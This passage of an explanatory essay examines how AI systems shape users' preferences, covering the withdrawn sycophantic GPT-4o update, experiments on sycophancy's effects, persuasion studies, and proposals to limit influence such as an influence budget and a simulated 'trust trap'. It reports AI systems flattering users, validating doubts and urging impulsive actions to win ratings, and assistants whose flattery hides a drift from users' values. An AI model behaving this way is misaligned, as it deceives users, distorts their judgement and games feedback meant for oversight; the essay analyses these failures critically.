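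Carroll and colleagues' own proposal allows influence as long as every version of the person would find the result at least as good as having no system. Of the policies that meet this condition, the system may use any that can't be made better for one version without being made worse for another. The rule would permit a tutor whose pupil is glad of the lessons throughout. In Bob's case, it permits only doing nothing. It would also stop a system from talking a committed conspiracy theorist out of his beliefs, because his present self would object.

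All of these attempts to avoid influence depend on knowing what would have happened without the system. Bob, for example, might have come across the same theories through a search engine or a cousin. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that this baseline is hard to define, and suggest being more cautious where it is hardest to define.

The remaining option is to choose one set of preferences as the correct one, such as those Bob would have if he knew all the facts, as in Harsanyi's test. This may work well if the choice is right, but the numbers in the table don't determine which choice is right. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same numbers could describe a system that gets Bob to go running. He hates the first run, loves running from the second day on, and would lose interest if he stopped. In this case, most people would want the system to go ahead.

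### Flattery and user ratings

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT then used, because the update had made the model sycophantic, meaning it tried to please users at the expense of honesty or good sense. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. The company finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had noticed the problem and changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version.

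The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the existing rewards. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. A small change in weights can be enough to make a flattering answer score higher than an honest one. Suppose the flattering answer scores 1 point lower on the main signal and 3 points higher on user ratings. If ratings make up 20% of the total and the main signal makes up the rest, the honest answer scores 0.2 points higher overall. If ratings make up 30%, the flattering answer scores 0.2 points higher.

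This is OpenAI's early assessment of its mistake, and the company published no comparison with a version trained without the ratings. The update also changed how the model used its memory of earlier chats, which may have contributed. The account still shows how OpenAI treated its users' judgements before and after the release. The small group of users who tried the update beforehand seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, and it followed the users' judgement and released the update. It later called this "the wrong call" and accepted that it was responsible for interpreting feedback correctly.

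OpenAI therefore corrected its users' judgements on the basis of its Model Spec, the published principles for how its models should behave, which discourage sycophancy. In Coyne's terms, the company stopped treating ratings as evidence and went back to extending its own views. The correction seems right in this case, but we can't tell from the ratings why people liked the update. Some may have enjoyed the warmth and discounted the praise, some may have thought the praise was accurate, and some may have come to want praise only after the model had given it for a while.

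In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This should help where users eventually tire of flattery, as they do of clickbait. It wouldn't help where flattery affects users as the assistant affected Alice, because people who have come to depend on agreement will be satisfied in the long term too. OpenAI also promised more personalisation, which lets users choose a less agreeable assistant or a more agreeable one.

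Experiments have begun to measure what agreement does to people. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) compared people who received sycophantic responses about conflicts with others with people who received less agreeable ones. These were the differences on the experiment's rating scales:

| Measure | Effect of sycophancy | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| How far participants thought they were in the right | +2.12 | 0.18 |
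| How likely they were to repair the relationship | −1.43 | 0.17 |
| How likely they were to use the system again | +0.76 | 0.19 |
| Quality of the response | +0.62 | 0.17 |
| Trust in the system's performance | +0.44 | 0.16 |
| Trust in the system morally | +0.55 | 0.18 |

All of these effects are larger than chance would plausibly produce. Making the system seem more human had no significant effect on how right people thought they were or on whether they would use it again. In another experiment, sycophancy had smaller effects on people's sense of being right (+1.03) and on their willingness to make amends (−0.49). Controlling for the type of conflict hardly changed either figure, though people discussing a case of excluding others were more willing to make amends.

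A developer who relied on the quality ratings would conclude that the sycophantic system was better. But its responses had also changed how people judged their own conduct. Both groups faced similar conflicts, so their average views of who was in the right can't both be accurate. The developer can't tell from the ratings which group's view was better, because the responses had already influenced the raters.

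The study is better evidence about judgements and intentions than about lasting preferences. Thinking you were right in a quarrel is a belief, and a friend's honest account of it might change your mind the next day. People who say they would use the system again may not do so, and months of use could have larger or smaller effects than one exchange.

Other experiments suggest that language models can change people's views. Jakesch and colleagues (2023), cited in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, found that people who wrote with the help of an opinionated model shifted their views on policy. Salvi and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4 was more persuasive than human opponents 64.4% of the time when it had basic demographic information about the person it was debating.

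### Proposals to govern how preferences change

If influence is unavoidable, developers could set limits on it. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran propose doing this instead of trying to keep preferences fixed. They describe people as having several layers of preference, from momentary wants through practical goals and personal commitments to general values. A system would try to improve people's well-being, as far as it can estimate it, but only in ways that satisfy five conditions:

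- It should not increase conflict between the layers beyond a set limit, for instance by feeding a momentary want that undermines a commitment.
- The person should be able to look back on what happened without too much regret.
- It should not move her preferences too far from where they would otherwise have gone.
- It should not make her factual beliefs less accurate.
- When it is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

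They also separate what the AI system does from how its designers present choices, for example by making one button easier to press. Otherwise, a company might blame the model for an influence that comes from the interface.

The limit on influence is the most precise condition. Let Δ(t) be the distance between the preferences we would expect at time t with the system and those we would expect under some baseline. Kanwal and Tran require that

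Δ(1) + Δ(2) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B, and Δ(t) ≤ δ_max at every time t.

Here B is the total budget for influence, T is the last period and δ_max is the limit for any one period. Suppose a reader's liking for long articles would stay at 7 out of 10 without a recommender system, but the system lowers it to 6.8, 6.5, 6.1 and 5.6 over four weeks. The distances from 7 are 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 1.4, which add up to 3. If the budget is 4 and the limit is 1, the system stays within the budget but exceeds the limit in the fourth week.

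The formula doesn't quite do what its designers want. δ_max limits how far preferences may be from the baseline, however quickly they got there, but the designers describe it as a limit on how fast preferences may shift. Any lasting change also eventually exceeds the budget. If the recommender lowered her liking by 0.2 and left it there, it would exceed the budget in week 21, even though her liking hadn't changed since week one. And because the formula compares expected preferences, a system that was equally likely to push her to either extreme could satisfy it. Better formulas could fix these problems, and Kanwal and Tran present theirs as a starting point.

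Their condition on beliefs seems the most useful, because it often gives a reason against a change without relying on anyone's preferences. It would forbid turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist if the theories are false, and assuring someone that she is in the right when the facts are against her. Looking back without regret is a weaker safeguard, because Bob has no regrets after becoming a conspiracy theorist. Lack of inner conflict is similarly weak, because a person can achieve it by giving up a hope, as people do when their preferences adapt to hardship.

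Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind worry less about systems that change people than about systems that keep them the same. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, they simulate 1,000 people who each have an assistant, in a society where the values that work best keep changing. Leaving out social influence and chance, their model comes down to two equations:

change in V = α(M − V) + w(E − V)

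change in M = λ(V − M)

V stands for the person's values, M for the assistant's picture of them and E for the values that work best in current conditions. The person learns from experience at rate w, and the assistant updates its picture at rate λ. They call α alignment strength, though it measures how strongly the assistant pulls the person back towards its picture of her. If E moves steadily at speed v, the person ends up behind it by

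lag = v(α + λ) / (λw)

With their default settings (α and λ both 0.1, w of 0.05) and a speed v of 0.002 per step, she lags by 0.08. Without the assistant's pull she would lag by 0.04, and with an α of 0.5 she would lag by 0.24. The distance between her and the assistant's picture of her is v/λ, or 0.02, however strong the pull is. In the model, people stop using an assistant only when this distance grows, so even at the strongest pull she keeps using it more than 99% of the time. She has no sign that anything is wrong, because she and the assistant have fallen behind together. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap.

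Flattery makes it harder to escape by hiding the mismatch between the assistant's picture of her values and her actual values. Suppose that picture is badly out of date and differs from her values by 0.5. In the model, she would use the assistant about 29% of the time. If flattery hides nine tenths of that mismatch's effect on her trust, she uses the assistant 88% of the time.

They propose weakening the assistant's pull towards a person's past when she has fallen behind a change in conditions, and updating its picture of her faster. In their simulations, this helps people adapt after a sudden change. The result partly follows from how they built the model. The assistant can only pull people towards their past and cannot help them understand what has changed, so weakening its influence is bound to help when conditions are changing. The simulations are more useful for showing how a system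 can match someone's preferences closely and still keep her from adapting than for estimating how often this happens.

### What would make an influence legitimate?

Each of these proposals needs a standard that it can't get from the preferences it is supposed to govern. Limiting influence requires choosing a baseline and how much influence to allow. Protecting beliefs requires someone to decide what the evidence supports. Weakening the assistant's pull when a person falls behind requires knowing E, the values that work best. Tomašev and colleagues write that they make no ethical claims and that resisting society can be a moral duty. But if everyone around Bob came to believe in conspiracy theories, believing them might be the best way for him to get along, and the adaptive assistant would let him drift towards them.

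Measuring the size of a change doesn't tell us whether to approve of it. In an experiment by Costello and colleagues (2024), which Tomašev and colleagues also cite, brief conversations with an AI system reduced people's conspiracy beliefs by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. A system that increased those beliefs by the same amount would use up just as much of the budget. We approve only of the reduction because we think the conspiracy theories are false.

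Kanwal and Tran accept much of this objection. They write that leaving people alone is a poor baseline where their existing preferences involve addiction, discrimination or violence, and that a human tutor may be the right comparison in education. They also grant that other sets of conditions besides their five are possible, and think their approach is stronger for making such value judgements explicit.

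The objection is sound, but needing a standard doesn't make all standards equally doubtful. People who disagree about the good life can often agree that a system shouldn't lie to them, hide what it is trying to achieve or make it hard to leave. Colburn's test for covert influence has some of this advantage, because it depends on whether the influence would survive if the person knew about it. A runner can know that an app is designed to make her enjoy running, and still enjoy it. If a chatbot praises a user only because praise raises its ratings, the praise will probably lose its effect once she knows that.

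These standards leave many cases undecided. A conspiracy theorist like Bob also wants the truth and believes he has it, so agreeing that systems shouldn't lie doesn't settle what Bob's system should tell him. Some influence is also objectionable even when it is disclosed, such as when an app is openly designed to increase the time users spend on it and succeeds. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, noting that people manage to help one another in acceptable ways without a theory of which of a person's preferences count when that person changes.

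People can also set some standards for themselves in advance, as Alice did when she asked her assistant to refuse unhealthy food. If she later asks for a burger, she may have a craving she foresaw, or her doctor may have told her she has recovered. An assistant that only followed her earlier instruction would refuse in both cases. She could have said which reasons for changing her mind it should accept, or set a date to review the instruction. The assistant would then be following a standard that she chose before it had much chance to influence her. This is harder to arrange for someone who has talked to such assistants since childhood, because they helped form even her earlier preferences.
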